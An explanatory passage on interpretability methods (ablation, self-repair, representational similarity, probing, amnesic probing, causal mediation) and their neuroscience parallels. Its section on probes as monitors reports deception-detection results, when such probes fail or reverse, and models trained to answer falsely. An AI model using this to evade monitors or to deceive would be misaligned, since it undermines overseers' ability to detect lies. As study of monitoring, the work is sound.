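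All this evidence concerns selectivity for the classes a network has to tell apart. Morcos and colleagues did not test selectivity for simpler features, and other researchers have changed a network's behaviour by manipulating units selective for recognisable concepts. Selectivity is therefore weak evidence that a unit matters, but it is not evidence that the unit is unimportant. The same caution applies to sparse autoencoder latents, because researchers usually label a latent by the passages that activate it most.

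### Lesions and stimulation

A lesion is damage to part of a brain. If an animal can no longer do something afterwards, the damaged part was in some sense necessary for it. To test whether a region is sufficient, researchers stimulate it and observe whether the behaviour or perception follows. For instance, electrically stimulating face-selective regions in people distorts how they see faces.

A component can pass one of these tests and fail the other. Suppose that components A and B are both normally active when a system produces some output:

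| How the system works | Remove A | Switch on A alone |
|---|---|---|
| Either A or B is enough | Output remains | Output appears |
| A and B must both be active | Output disappears | No output |

Neuropsychologists also look for double dissociations. If damage to region 1 impairs reading but not arithmetic, reading may be the harder task, and any damage might affect it first. If damage to region 2 impairs arithmetic but not reading, a difference in difficulty can't explain both results. Researchers usually conclude that the two tasks rely on at least partly separate mechanisms.

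Ablation is the network counterpart of a brain lesion. The researcher replaces a component's activity with another value, commonly zero, its average, or its activity on some other input (resample ablation). The component's measured importance depends partly on this choice. Morcos and colleagues found that fixing units at their average activity did more damage to the image networks they studied than fixing them at zero, even though the average might seem closer to what later layers usually receive.

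For steering, the counterpart of stimulation, the researcher adds a multiple of a direction to an activation:

new activation = old activation + c × direction

In the invented example from the first section, the direction for "the subject is singular" was (0.6, 0, 0.8), and the activation after a plural subject was (4, 5, −3). Adding the direction with c = 5 changes the activation to (7, 5, 1) and raises its dot product with the direction from 0 to 5. If the model then gives "has" a higher probability than "have", adding the direction is enough to produce a singular verb in that sentence.

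Changing a behaviour by steering along one direction would not show that the model normally relies on that direction alone. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) warn in *Representation biases* that a strong intervention on one feature can overwhelm the contributions of others. A researcher may conclude that the steered feature is the only mechanism behind a behaviour when it is one of several.

### Self-repair

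Ablation can also underestimate a component's importance, because other parts of the network may compensate. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported that after one attention layer of a language model was ablated, another layer partly compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and so favors networks that develop backups. The same experiments found late feedforward layers that normally lower the score of the most likely next token. If such a layer lowers the score by less when an ablation has already reduced it, the ablation's measured effect shrinks even though no component has taken over the ablated layer's work.

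Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured the effect for individual attention heads. They used the fact that a token's final score is a sum of direct contributions from the model's components:

self-repair = change in the token's score − change in the head's direct contribution

For example, suppose a head contributes 2 points to the correct token. Ablating it removes those 2 points, but the final score drops by only 0.5. Self-repair is then −0.5 − (−2) = 1.5 points.

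Many heads in the later layers of Pythia-1B, a small open model, showed self-repair when tested on a million tokens of text. The repair was incomplete, and ablating a head usually still caused a small but noticeable change in the score. Self-repair occurred even for heads in the last layer, which have no attention heads or feedforward blocks after them. Only the final rescaling of the activation could have compensated for their loss, so self-repair does not always mean that the model has a backup head.

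Brains compensate too, but experiments on them can overstate a region's importance instead of understating it. Hu and colleagues describe a region involved in zebra finch song. Suddenly silencing it disrupts singing at once, while a bird with a permanent lesion there recovers. The sudden silencing also disturbs circuits downstream, which makes the region look more essential than it is. A bird's brain has days to adapt to a lesion, whereas a language model compensates within a single run, with its weights fixed throughout the experiment.

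### Lesions in a microprocessor

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested these methods on a system that engineers already understand completely, the MOS 6502 processor. The chip was used in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, in the Atari games console. Other researchers had photographed it under a microscope and worked out all its connections, and a simulation reproduced the state of each of its 3,510 transistors. The three "behaviours" were the video games *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. The simulation started each game and ran it for ten seconds, with nobody playing.

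Engineers describe this processor as a machine that repeats a short cycle. It reads an instruction from memory, decodes it, and uses the decoded signals to switch on the relevant parts, such as a circuit that adds the numbers in two registers (small stores for one number each). Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether neuroscience methods would lead to a description like that.

For the lesion study they forced one transistor at a time to stay on and checked whether each game still drew its first frame.

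| Result of the lesion | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| All three games still start | 1,565 |
| One game fails | 186 |
| Two games fail | 200 |
| All three games fail | 1,560 |

(The published counts add up to one more than the total.)

No transistor on the chip is specialised for a game; transistors form parts of general circuits such as adders. If only one of the three games uses a certain instruction while it starts up, damage to that instruction's circuit will stop only that game, though a fourth game might use the instruction too. But a neuroscientist who found 186 cells that were each essential to a single behaviour might well call some of them "*Donkey Kong* cells". A transistor that only *Donkey Kong* needs and another that only *Space Invaders* needs even meet the formal definition of a double dissociation.

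The lesions showed which transistors each game needed to start, but it would be a mistake to infer a transistor's function from the name of the behaviour that failed. Researchers can make the same mistake with language models if they ablate a head, test only a few tasks, and name the head after the task on which the model does worse.

The other methods also found structure that was real but unhelpful:

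- Jonas and Kording treated each switch from off to on as a nerve impulse and plotted tuning curves. Some transistors were strongly tuned to the brightness of the last pixel drawn, although none of the examples they showed was directly involved in setting it.
- Average activity in regions of the chip showed rhythms similar to those of brain recordings. These were by-products of the computation.
- Granger causality, which tests whether one signal's past helps predict another's future, correctly found that the registers affect the accumulator (the register that holds results). It missed the influence in the other direction.
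- A method that compressed the activity of all the transistors into six components found some that followed the processor's clock and its signal for reading and writing memory. This revealed little about how the chip processes information.

Jonas and Kording acknowledge that a brain is very different from a processor and that they tested naive uses of these methods. They agree that a good experimenter would choose a narrower behaviour than starting a game, and say the lesions would have meant more if they could have controlled exactly which code the processor ran. Better theories would also have helped, since someone who knows that processors contain adders can search for one. Their conclusion that more data alone won't produce understanding seems well supported, because they had complete, noiseless data on every transistor.

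### Comparing whole populations

In *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, Lindsay (2022) proposed artificial networks as a more suitable testing ground because they resemble brains more closely. Researchers have since used them to test representational similarity analysis (RSA), which Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini introduced in 2008.

RSA addresses the problem that the neurons of two systems do not correspond one to one. No cell in a monkey's brain is "the same" as unit 212 of a network. Researchers can, however, ask whether the two systems treat the same stimuli as alike. In the version that *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (2026) uses, the steps are:

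1. Show both systems the same set of images and record their responses.
2. Within each system, compute 1 minus the correlation between the responses to every pair of images. This gives one table of dissimilarities per system.
3. Correlate the two tables. A high correlation means that images that are alike for one system tend to be alike for the other.

Neuroscientists use such scores to find brain regions that represent stimuli similarly, to compare species, and to choose between computer models of a region, as *The topology of representational geometry* explains.

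Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, brought a close relative of RSA to the study of networks. They credit the neuroscience literature as an inspiration. The formula itself came from machine learning, where it was called centered kernel alignment (CKA), and its simplest version matches statistics published in 1951 and 1976. For n inputs, let X be a table with one row per input and one column per neuron of the first network, and let Y be the same for the second network. After subtracting each column's average,

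linear CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

Each entry of YᵀX pairs one neuron from each network and sums the product of their activities over all inputs. The double bars mean the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The numerator also equals the dot product of XXᵀ and YYᵀ, the two networks' tables of similarities between inputs. Linear CKA is therefore the cosine similarity of those tables and ranges from 0 to 1.

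The CKA score stays the same if someone rotates either network's activations or multiplies them all by one number, but it changes if someone stretches some directions more than others. Kornblith and colleagues chose this because, if a layer has at least as many neurons as there are test inputs, stretching and mixing can generally turn its activations into those of any other such layer. An index unaffected by these changes would therefore give every pair of such layers the same score. CKA could match corresponding layers in networks trained from different random starting points, which earlier indexes had failed to do.

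### Similar scores, different computations

Sensitivity to stretching has a drawback. Suppose four inputs cover every combination of an easy feature and a hard one, each either +1 or −1. Network A computes both but represents the easy one three times as strongly, so its activations are (3, 1), (3, −1), (−3, 1) and (−3, −1). Network B represents only the easy feature and network C only the hard one. Network D represents both equally strongly, as (3, 3), (3, −3) and so on, but its next layer has smaller weights for the hard feature, so its outputs are identical to A's.

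| Compared with A | What it computes | Linear CKA |
|---|---|---|
| B | Easy feature only | 0.99 |
| C | Hard feature only | 0.11 |
| D | Exactly the same as A | 0.78 |

For B, the numerator is 12² = 144 and the denominator is 36.2 × 4 = 144.9. The strong feature dominates both, so A scores as more similar to a network that cannot do half the task than to one with the same outputs as A.

Trained networks can have an imbalance like this. Lampinen and colleagues describe a network that learned an easy feature and a hard one, and computed both perfectly on new data. The easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variance in the layer before the output, and the hard one for about 5%. Under RSA, the network looked very similar to networks trained only on the easy task and very different from those trained only on the hard one. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning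 order, position, and more* (2024) adds that two networks computing the same kind of hard function over two sets of features can look less similar to each other than each does to a network computing only simple features.

Part of the reason is that networks tend to learn easy features first, and features learned first take up more of the variance. Networks can also represent a hard feature in several ways that are not linear transformations of one another. The high score for the easy-task network is partly right, since the two networks do share a computation, but it is misleading as a guide to everything they do.

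In *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) produced the mismatch deliberately. They trained two groups of networks on handwritten digits and gave one group an extra training objective that changed how its units clustered. RSA and CKA scores showed no statistically significant change, but the groups differed in which parts of the input affected their outputs, how their weights were structured, and how well they handled unfamiliar data. The May 2026 version notes that these measures were not designed to show that two systems share the same circuits. The results therefore count more against a common interpretation of the scores, as evidence of shared circuits, than against the measures themselves.

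Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023), in *System Identification of Neural Systems*, asked whether such scores could identify a known system. They put an artificial network in place of the brain and compared it with several candidates, including one of the same design. CKA gave the correct design the highest score, although some others came close. Linear regression, another standard method, sometimes gave a wrong design the highest score. It matched some layers of a network without feedback connections to a network with them, which in a real study would have led to a false conclusion about the brain's wiring.

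The scores were less useful for identifying a target's general type of architecture. Han and colleagues used CKA to compare targets with 12 networks based on convolution (small filters that slide across the image) and 14 based on attention. In 7 layers of one convolutional target and 7 layers of the attention target, the scores of the two kinds of network did not differ significantly. More natural images and more recorded units improved identification.

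*Contravariance Theory* (2026) shows that duplicating or rescaling features can make RSA scores arbitrarily different for networks that compute the same function, as with networks A and D. As a possible correction, it proposes isolating the part of the representation that matters for the task and comparing only that, which requires knowing what the task is.

### Five principles

Hu and colleagues turn lessons of this kind into five principles for interpretability research. They add a preliminary one, numbered zero, that every conclusion depends on how the researcher measured, as with the choice of replacement value in an ablation. The others are:

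1. Treat the object of explanation as a hypothesis. A method that finds selective neurons does not show that neurons are the right level, and the researcher should check populations and circuits as well.
2. Distinguish information that is present from information that the system uses. Researchers can decode the category of an object from many parts of the human visual system, but only some of those parts predict how people categorise it.
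3. Distinguish causal relevance from causal role. An ablation may show that a head matters without showing what it does. The researcher should state the operation the head is supposed to perform and predict which later quantities will change and which won't.
4. Distinguish the roles of components from their organisation. In mice preparing a movement, researchers briefly silenced a motor area in one hemisphere, and its activity soon returned to its earlier pattern. After they silenced both hemispheres, it did not recover before the movement was due. Each side can maintain the plan and restore it in the other.
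5. Look for what stays the same across conditions, and then reconsider the original object. Individual SAE latents may differ between training runs while the subspaces they occupy are reproducible, which suggests that the subspace is the better unit of explanation.

Researchers can follow the principles in any order, and a single study may address only some of them. The principles are sensible, but most restate distinctions that neuroscientists had already made, and Hu and colleagues do not test whether following them leads to more reliable conclusions.

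Hu and colleagues also argue that research on image networks "followed a remarkably similar historical path" to neuroscience, despite the precedents there. Neuroscientists first treated selective cells as explanations, then turned to populations, and later asked what the rest of the brain does with the information. This claim is milder than saying that interpretability researchers repeated neuroscience's errors. The warning about selectivity came fairly quickly, and it came from neuroscience. Morcos and colleagues took their index from that field and cited its work on populations of unselective neurons.

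The case is stronger that interpretability studies confuse location with explanation. In *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024) argue that many studies find a component with a causal effect and stop there. They cite work on factual recall in language models, where finding the layers that carried a fact did not reliably show where to edit it. Neuroscientists had long known which brain circuits speech depends on, but they understood the parts better only after someone proposed the steps of the computation.

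### What exact intervention adds

Interpretability researchers can reply that neuroscience's difficulties come largely from working with brains. In his essay *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), Chris Olah lists reasons why networks are easier to study, the first being that a researcher can record every neuron's response to any number of stimuli. Han and colleagues estimate that recordings of single neurons in the visual cortex typically cover a few hundred sites, while the primary visual cortex alone has about 35 million neurons. Researchers can also change any unit of a network by an exact amount, rerun the same input, and then restore the original perfectly, which no surgeon can do with a brain.

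This access solves some of the problems above. Rushing and Nanda could measure self-repair because they could compare the same model on the same text with and without a head. But Jonas and Kording had equally good access to their microprocessor, and it did not lead them to the adders.

Researchers still have to decide what to change when they intervene. Lampinen and colleagues note that interventions usually target features that other methods have already found, and those methods are biased towards features with high variance. The worst case is a system that computes on encrypted information. Its activations would contain everything it used, but ordinary analysis could not decode it. Cryptographers have shown that such computation is possible, although it is too slow for most practical uses.

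Changing units one at a time also misses backups. If either of two heads is enough, researchers have to remove both to see that the model needs one of them. A model with 1,000 heads has 499,500 pairs and over 166 million groups of three, so researchers can test single heads exhaustively but need a hypothesis to choose among larger groups.

Interpretability researchers have the control that Jonas and Kording wanted, because they can choose what the model processes. They can compare two sentences that differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural, which isolates one computation much better than starting a video game does. Activation patching relies on pairs like this.

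## Probing: reading linguistic properties from activations

Before researchers intervene on a network, they usually want to know what information its activations contain. The standard tool is the probe, a classifier trained to predict a chosen property from activations. Neuroscientists use much the same procedure on brain recordings and call it decoding.

### How to train a probe

Part of speech makes a good first example because it can depend on context. "Love" is a noun in some sentences and a verb in others. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, read parts of speech from ELMo, a 2018 language model with an older design than the transformer. They worked as follows:

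1. Take text in which linguists have labelled every word. Hewitt and Liang used the Penn Treebank, which has 45 tags, and trained on 39,832 of its sentences.
2. Run each sentence through the model without changing its weights, and save one layer's activation for each word.
3. Train the probe to predict the tag from the activation alone. A linear probe has one direction and one constant per tag. It takes the dot product of the activation with each direction, adds the constant, and converts the 45 results into probabilities. Training adjusts the directions and constants so that the correct tags get high probabilities.
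4. Measure the probe's accuracy on sentences that it was not trained on.

A linear probe labelled the part of speech of 97.2% of words correctly from ELMo's first layer, but that accuracy is hard to interpret without a baseline. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, used a larger probe and got 97.5% from the same layer and 93.7% from the layer below, which represents each word without its context. Most words are nearly always the same part of speech, so a probe does well even if the activation only identifies the word. Only the 3.8-point difference between the layers is evidence that the model used the rest of the sentence.

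### Linguists' questions and neuroscientists' methods

Computational linguists supplied the labels and many of the questions. *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks* (Adi, Kermany and colleagues, 2016) tested whether a model's single vector for a sentence revealed its length, its words and their order. *Probing for semantic evidence of composition by means of simple classification tasks* (Ettinger, Elgohary and Resnik, 2016) proposed testing whether such vectors recorded who did what to whom. A classifier would have to separate "the professor recommended the student" from "the student recommended the professor", which contain the same words.

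Neuroscientists started doing this earlier. Analysts of brain scans used to look for places where activity rose or fell. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) explains that pattern analysis was meant to find out what information the activity contains. *Decoding dynamic brain patterns from evoked responses* (2016) illustrates how a classifier can tell two kinds of picture apart by combining responses from two measuring points, even when each point responds almost identically to both kinds. In 2005, Yukiyasu Kamitani and Frank Tong decoded the angle of striped patterns from scans of people's visual cortex, in a study that *Interpreting Encoding and Decoding Models* (2018) calls seminal. The steps match those above, including testing the classifier on recordings it was not trained on.

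Did interpretability researchers get the idea from there? Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021), in *Probing artificial neural networks*, write that probing originated in neuroscience and that several groups later introduced it to the study of networks. They list four papers from 2016, and at least three of these are weak evidence for a direct import:

- Ettinger, Elgohary and Resnik say only that their method "resembles" the decoding of brain activity, and they also cite an earlier language-processing paper that used classifiers in this way.
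- Adi and colleagues do not mention brain decoding in their review of related work.
- Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compare their probes to thermometers. They started from information theory and cite no brain-imaging studies.

The last layer of an image classifier is itself a linear classifier, so a machine-learning researcher could easily think of attaching another one to an earlier layer. The basic procedure seems more likely to have been invented independently than borrowed, although some of these researchers may have known of the brain studies without citing them.

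The influence of neuroscience is clearer in *Assessing Composition in Sentence Vector Representations* (2018). Ettinger, Elgohary and colleagues write that their approach was inspired by multivariate pattern analysis, a neuroscience technique for decoding. They also took their strict controls from the study of the brain. A result from Adi and colleagues shows why they wanted such controls. One of the sentence vectors Adi and colleagues tested was the average of the sentence's word vectors, which is the same for any word order. Given this average and two words from the sentence, a classifier could still tell which came first 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. It had probably learned that some words tend to come before others in English. Ettinger and colleagues used such averages as a check. If a classifier given only these averages beats chance on a task that requires word order,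 the test sentences contain a giveaway and the researcher has to change them.

Neuroscientists also had a name for a deeper problem, "decoding from the retina". All visual information reaches the brain through the retina, so a powerful enough classifier might identify objects from retinal activity, but that would not mean the retina recognises objects. The same problem arises in a network where each layer computes its output from the layer before, because a later layer cannot contain information about the input that the earlier one lacked.

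Alain and Bengio trained linear probes at different depths of a 50-layer image network to identify which of 1,000 categories a picture belonged to. The error rate fell from 99% at the input to 31% near the output. The network had added no information about the picture, but it had rearranged the information so that a linear classifier could use it. A common argument for linear probes in both fields is that if a linear probe can read a property, the next layer could probably read it too. Ivanova and colleagues point out that this argument is imperfect, because the next layer is usually nonlinear and may be able to use information that a linear probe can't find.

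Neuroscientists also build encoding models, which predict activity from a property rather than the property from the activity, but this practice had hardly spread to artificial neural networks by 2021. An encoding model measures how much of the activity the property explains, which can be very little even when a decoder succeeds. In the network that Lampinen and colleagues studied, for example, a decoder would presumably read the hard feature well, but an encoding model would show that the feature explains little of the activity.

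### A parse tree as distances

A part-of-speech probe handles one word at a time. Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, looked for the whole parse tree, which links each word to the word it depends on. Hewitt's introduction to the method, *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, uses the sentence "The chef who went to the store was out of food". "Store" is right next to "was", but the chef, not the store, is out of food. In the tree, "chef" is one step from "was" and "store" is four steps away (was – chef – went – to – store).

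The structural probe learns a matrix B, which it applies to every word's activation h. The squared distance between two transformed activations should then approximate the number of steps between the words:

steps between words i and j ≈ ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²

Training adjusts B to make the two sides as close as possible for all pairs of words in each labelled sentence. The same B is used for every sentence.

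To see why the distance is squared, suppose that B sends the five words on the path to these points:

- was: (0, 0, 0, 0)
- chef: (1, 0, 0, 0)
- went: (1, 1, 0, 0)
- to: (1, 1, 1, 0)
- store: (1, 1, 1, 1)

Each step in the tree adds 1 along a new axis, so the squared distance between any two words equals the number of steps between them. From "was" to "store" it is 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4, and from "chef" to "store" it is 3. Unsquared distances could not represent every tree. If three words all depend on a fourth, each is one step from the fourth and two steps from the other two, so the fourth would have to lie halfway between every pair of the others, which is impossible.

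The researcher recovers a tree by connecting all the words with the links that have the smallest total predicted distance. A second matrix, trained to predict each word's depth in the tree, gives the direction of the links. Hewitt and Manning found suitable matrices for ELMo and for BERT, an early transformer, but not for simpler baselines.

The distances do not show the type of a link, such as subject or object. *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (2024) therefore introduced the Polar Probe, which also predicts the type and direction of each link. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) studied both probes.

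The structural probe is also not the best way to extract a tree. In *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser*, a more traditional parser with the same small set of parameters beat it in seven of nine languages on one of two measures, by 11.1 points in English. The structural probe is interesting mainly because it tests a specific hypothesis, that one fixed linear transformation turns distances into syntax. If that is true, it tells us about the shape of the model's representations, even if another method recovers more links. It does not show that the model uses those distances to predict words.

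### Who learned the task, the model or the probe?

A probe learns from labelled examples, so its accuracy may reflect its own training more than the model's. Hewitt and Liang point out that if the activations preserve all the information in the input, a flexible enough probe with enough data could learn any task. Even if the model did learn the property, it may not use it. Ivanova and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment in which Ravichander and her co-workers inserted a property at random into half of the inputs, and probes could still decode it.

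Hewitt and Liang designed control tasks to deal with the first of these worries. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it the same wherever the word occurred, so that "walk" might always count as a conjunction. No language model could have learned these tags in training, so a probe can only get them right by memorising them word by word. Hewitt and Liang then defined

selectivity = accuracy on the real tags − accuracy on the random tags

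| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes are equally accurate on the real tags, but the largest can also memorise nearly all the random ones. When the task was to find the word that each word depends on, a large probe scored slightly higher on the random version than on the real one (93.0% against 92.3%). Dropout, then the most popular way to restrain probes, did not reliably help. Linear probes also memorised, reaching 71% accuracy on random tags.

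Measuring selectivity can also change a conclusion about the model. The linear probe was more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer, which makes it easier for the probe to memorise their tags.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises the design of control tasks. In real language, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but a control task always gives it the same tag, so the best possible solver just memorises each word's tag. High selectivity therefore shows that a probe has not memorised words one by one, but the probe could still have learned to combine clues from context that the model itself never combined.

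### Counting the effort

Voita and Titov measured how much effort it takes to extract the labels from the activations. They used the principle of minimum description length, which the information theorist Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the activations but only Alice has the tags, and she wants to send them to him in as few bits as possible. If both have a probe that gives the correct tag a probability of p, sending that tag takes −log₂ p bits. A probability of 1/2 takes 1 bit, and a probability of 0.99 takes less than 0.02 bits. Without a probe, each tag takes about 5.5 bits, because there are 45 possible tags.

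Bob doesn't have Alice's trained probe, however, and the total has to account for that. In the simpler of Voita and Titov's two versions, Alice never sends the probe:

1. She sends the tags for the first 0.1% of the data at the full price.
2. Both of them train identical probes on the tags sent so far.
3. She uses the probe to send the next portion, which is cheap if the probe already predicts well.
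4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 with portions that roughly double in size, until Bob has all the tags.

The description length is the total number of bits Alice sends. If a simple rule connects activations to tags, the probe learns it early and the remaining tags take few bits. If the tags are arbitrary, the probe needs to train on many more words before it predicts well, and Alice has to send more bits until then.

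On ELMo's bottom layer, the larger probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones (96.3% against 93.7%), which on its own would suggest that the layer represents random tags better than grammar. But the real tags had a shorter description length, 173 kilobits against 302. On the first layer the difference was much larger, 96 against 515. Of the ten probe designs Voita and Titov tried on the bottom layer, eight were more accurate on the random tags, but the random tags never had the shorter description length.

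They also compared ELMo with a copy whose weights above the bottom layer were random. A probe predicted parts of speech from the copy's activations with 95.7% accuracy, only about two percentage points lower than from the trained model's, but the description length was about 50% greater.

Selectivity ranks ELMo's second layer above the first for parts of speech, but description length ranks the first higher (96 kilobits for the real tags, against 115 for the second). Selectivity penalises layers that make arbitrary tags easy to memorise, while description length counts only the bits needed to encode the real tags. A researcher asking which layer "best represents" parts of speech has to decide what that means before choosing a measure.

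Both methods are still in use. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) used control tasks, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes how to implement description-length probes. Neither method shows whether the model uses the information the probe detects.

### Deleting the property

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether BERT uses a property by deleting it from the model's activations and checking whether the predictions changed. This is a kind of ablation applied to a property instead of a component. They trained a linear probe, removed the directions it relied on from every activation, trained a new probe on what was left, and repeated this until no linear probe did noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. As a control, they removed an equal number of random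 directions.

They began with the final layer, where BERT's original accuracy at predicting words was 94%:

| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Directions removed | Word accuracy without random directions (%) | Word accuracy without the property (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 tags) | 92.3 | 264 | 89.7 | 61.9 |
| Type of named entity | 93.5 | 133 | 92.6 | 83.1 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 93.8 | 94.2 |
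| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 93.9 | 94.3 |

A probe could read phrase boundaries from BERT's activations far more accurately than the 59% expected from guessing, yet BERT predicted words equally well without that information. Elazar and colleagues found no correlation between how accurately a probe could read a property and how much that property mattered to BERT's word predictions, though they compared only six properties.

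The finding about phrase boundaries is weaker than it looks, because BERT reached 94% accuracy only when the word it had to predict was visible. In training, it mostly fills in hidden words. When Elazar and colleagues hid the words, accuracy dropped to about 58%. Removing information about phrase starts then lowered accuracy by 0.8 points, and removing information about phrase ends lowered it by 1.5, compared with 0.3 and 0.4 for random directions. Phrase boundaries also mattered most in the middle layers in that setting, so BERT may have used them there and not in the final ones.

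Removing part-of-speech information had a large effect in both settings, though the size varied with the type of word. With the words hidden, accuracy fell from 78% to 4% on conjunctions, but only from 43% to 34% on nouns. In some sentences BERT replaced "and" with "rotate" and "a" with "final".

The method removes only information that a linear probe can find, and later layers could sometimes recover a property that Elazar and colleagues had deleted from an earlier layer. It can also remove too much. To delete the labels of grammatical links, they had to remove 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions. Removing the same number of random directions left an accuracy of only 12%, so that case is weak evidence about the labels themselves.

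### Probes as monitors

Much recent work uses probes to monitor models rather than to study grammar. A monitor has to keep working on inputs unlike those it was trained on, but it does not have to establish that the model uses the property it detects. Probes are attractive as monitors because they read activations the model already computes, so running them takes very little extra computation. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) found them a cost-effective way to detect misuse of Google's models, such as attempts to get help with cyberattacks. But probes trained on short inputs did not generalise to long ones, and much of the paper is about reducing that failure.

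A probe can detect hallucination, where a model states something false as fact, without providing a way to correct it. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) steered seven models along the probe's direction and corrected none of the hallucinations. Similarly, linear probes in AxBench detected concepts well but steered poorly. The failed steering does not prove that the models ignore the information, because the direction that separates the examples best need not be the one that later layers use. In models with more than 410 million parameters, the model's confidence in its output detected hallucinations better than the probe did. However, the probe could detect them before the model had written anything.

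The results on deception vary even more. The usual measure is the ranking score that AxBench used for detection, where guessing gives 0.5. According to *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a 2025 study by Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained probes on contrasting honest and deceptive instructions, and the probes scored between 0.96 and 0.999 on new kinds of strategic deception. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) notes that earlier work on strategic deception had good results in several settings but warned that the probes were not yet robust.

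Even a perfect score may not show that a probe has found the intended property. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on a small model's lies about geography scored 1.000 on the model's lies about science and history, and the other combinations of topics did equally well. But each topic had only 12 facts, and *Rift* cautions that the probe may have learned the fixed template of the responses instead of anything specific to lying.

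In harder tests, some probes did worse than guessing. *The Truth Was Never Gone* cites a 2026 study of four models trained with reinforcement learning on automatically checked answers. On unfamiliar kinds of input, the average probe score fell to 0.376, with large differences between cases, even though the training had not targeted the probe. Another study reported a score of 0.374 for models prompted to deceive.

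A probe that scores well below 0.5 is still detecting relevant information. At a score of zero, it separates the two groups perfectly but ranks every pair the wrong way round. This reversal probably happens because, when a model answers honestly, the true answer is also the one it is about to give. A probe trained only on honest answers can learn to read either, and if it learns to read the coming answer, it will get every lie backwards. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, probes trained only on honest answers scored near zero at the final layer, while probes trained on a mixture of honest and deceptive contexts scored 1.000. The mixture worked even for a model that had learned through rewards to answer falsely every time. However, developers need examples of deception they have already identified to build such a mixture.

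## Causal mediation and causal abstraction

A probe can show that an activation contains a property, and deleting the property can show that the model needs it, but neither shows which components carry the information from input to output. Epidemiologists had a similar problem with treatments that affect patients through several routes at once, and their definitions are now the basis of one of the most common causal experiments in interpretability.

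### Direct and indirect effects

Judea Pearl's *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001) describes a drug that helps patients but also gives them headaches. The patients take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin has its own effect on the disease. The aspirin is a mediator because it lies on a causal path between the treatment and the outcome. A manufacturer that wants to eliminate the headaches needs to know how well the drug would work without the extra aspirin.

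Let Y(x, z) be a patient's health under treatment x with an amount z of aspirin, where x is 1 with the drug and 0 without it. Let Z(x) be the amount of aspirin that the patient would take under treatment x. James Robins and Sander Greenland had analysed such effects in epidemiology in 1992, and Pearl gave them these general definitions:

total effect = Y(1, Z(1)) − Y(0, Z(0))

natural direct effect = Y(1, Z(0)) − Y(0, Z(0))

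natural indirect effect = Y(0, Z(1)) − Y(0, Z(0))

For the direct effect, the patient gets the drug but takes as much aspirin as they would have taken without the drug. For the indirect effect, the patient doesn't get the drug but takes as much aspirin as they would have taken with it. Averaging each effect over all patients gives the effect for the population.

These effects are called "natural" to distinguish them from the controlled direct effect, Y(1, z) − Y(0, z), for which everyone takes the same amount z. There is no controlled indirect effect, because holding other variables constant can't switch off the drug's direct path.

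In a linear model, the direct and indirect effects add up to the total. If the treatment and the mediator interact, they may not. Here are three patients who each take aspirin only if they get the drug:

| What improves the patient's health | Total | Direct | Indirect | Direct + indirect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The drug adds 2 points and aspirin adds 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| The two together add 3 points, and neither helps alone | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
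| Either one adds 3 points, and the other then adds nothing | 3 | 3 | 3 | 6 |

Pearl proved that the total effect always equals the direct effect of starting the drug minus the indirect effect of stopping it. The indirect effect of stopping is the change when a treated patient keeps taking the drug but cuts their aspirin to the amount they would take without it. For the second patient, the direct effect is 0 and the indirect effect of stopping is −3, so the total effect is 0 − (−3) = 3. In a linear model, the indirect effect of stopping is the indirect effect of starting with the opposite sign, so the total effect is the sum of the direct and indirect effects of starting.

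### Counterfactuals in people and in networks

A randomised trial can measure the average total effect. The indirect effect also requires Y(0, Z(1)), the health of an untreated patient who takes the amount of aspirin they would have taken if given the drug. Researchers can learn that amount only by treating the patient, who is then no longer untreated. Robins and Greenland pointed out that researchers would have to test the same people under both conditions, which they can rarely do. Randomising the aspirin as well doesn't solve the problem, because it doesn't show how much each patient would have chosen to take.

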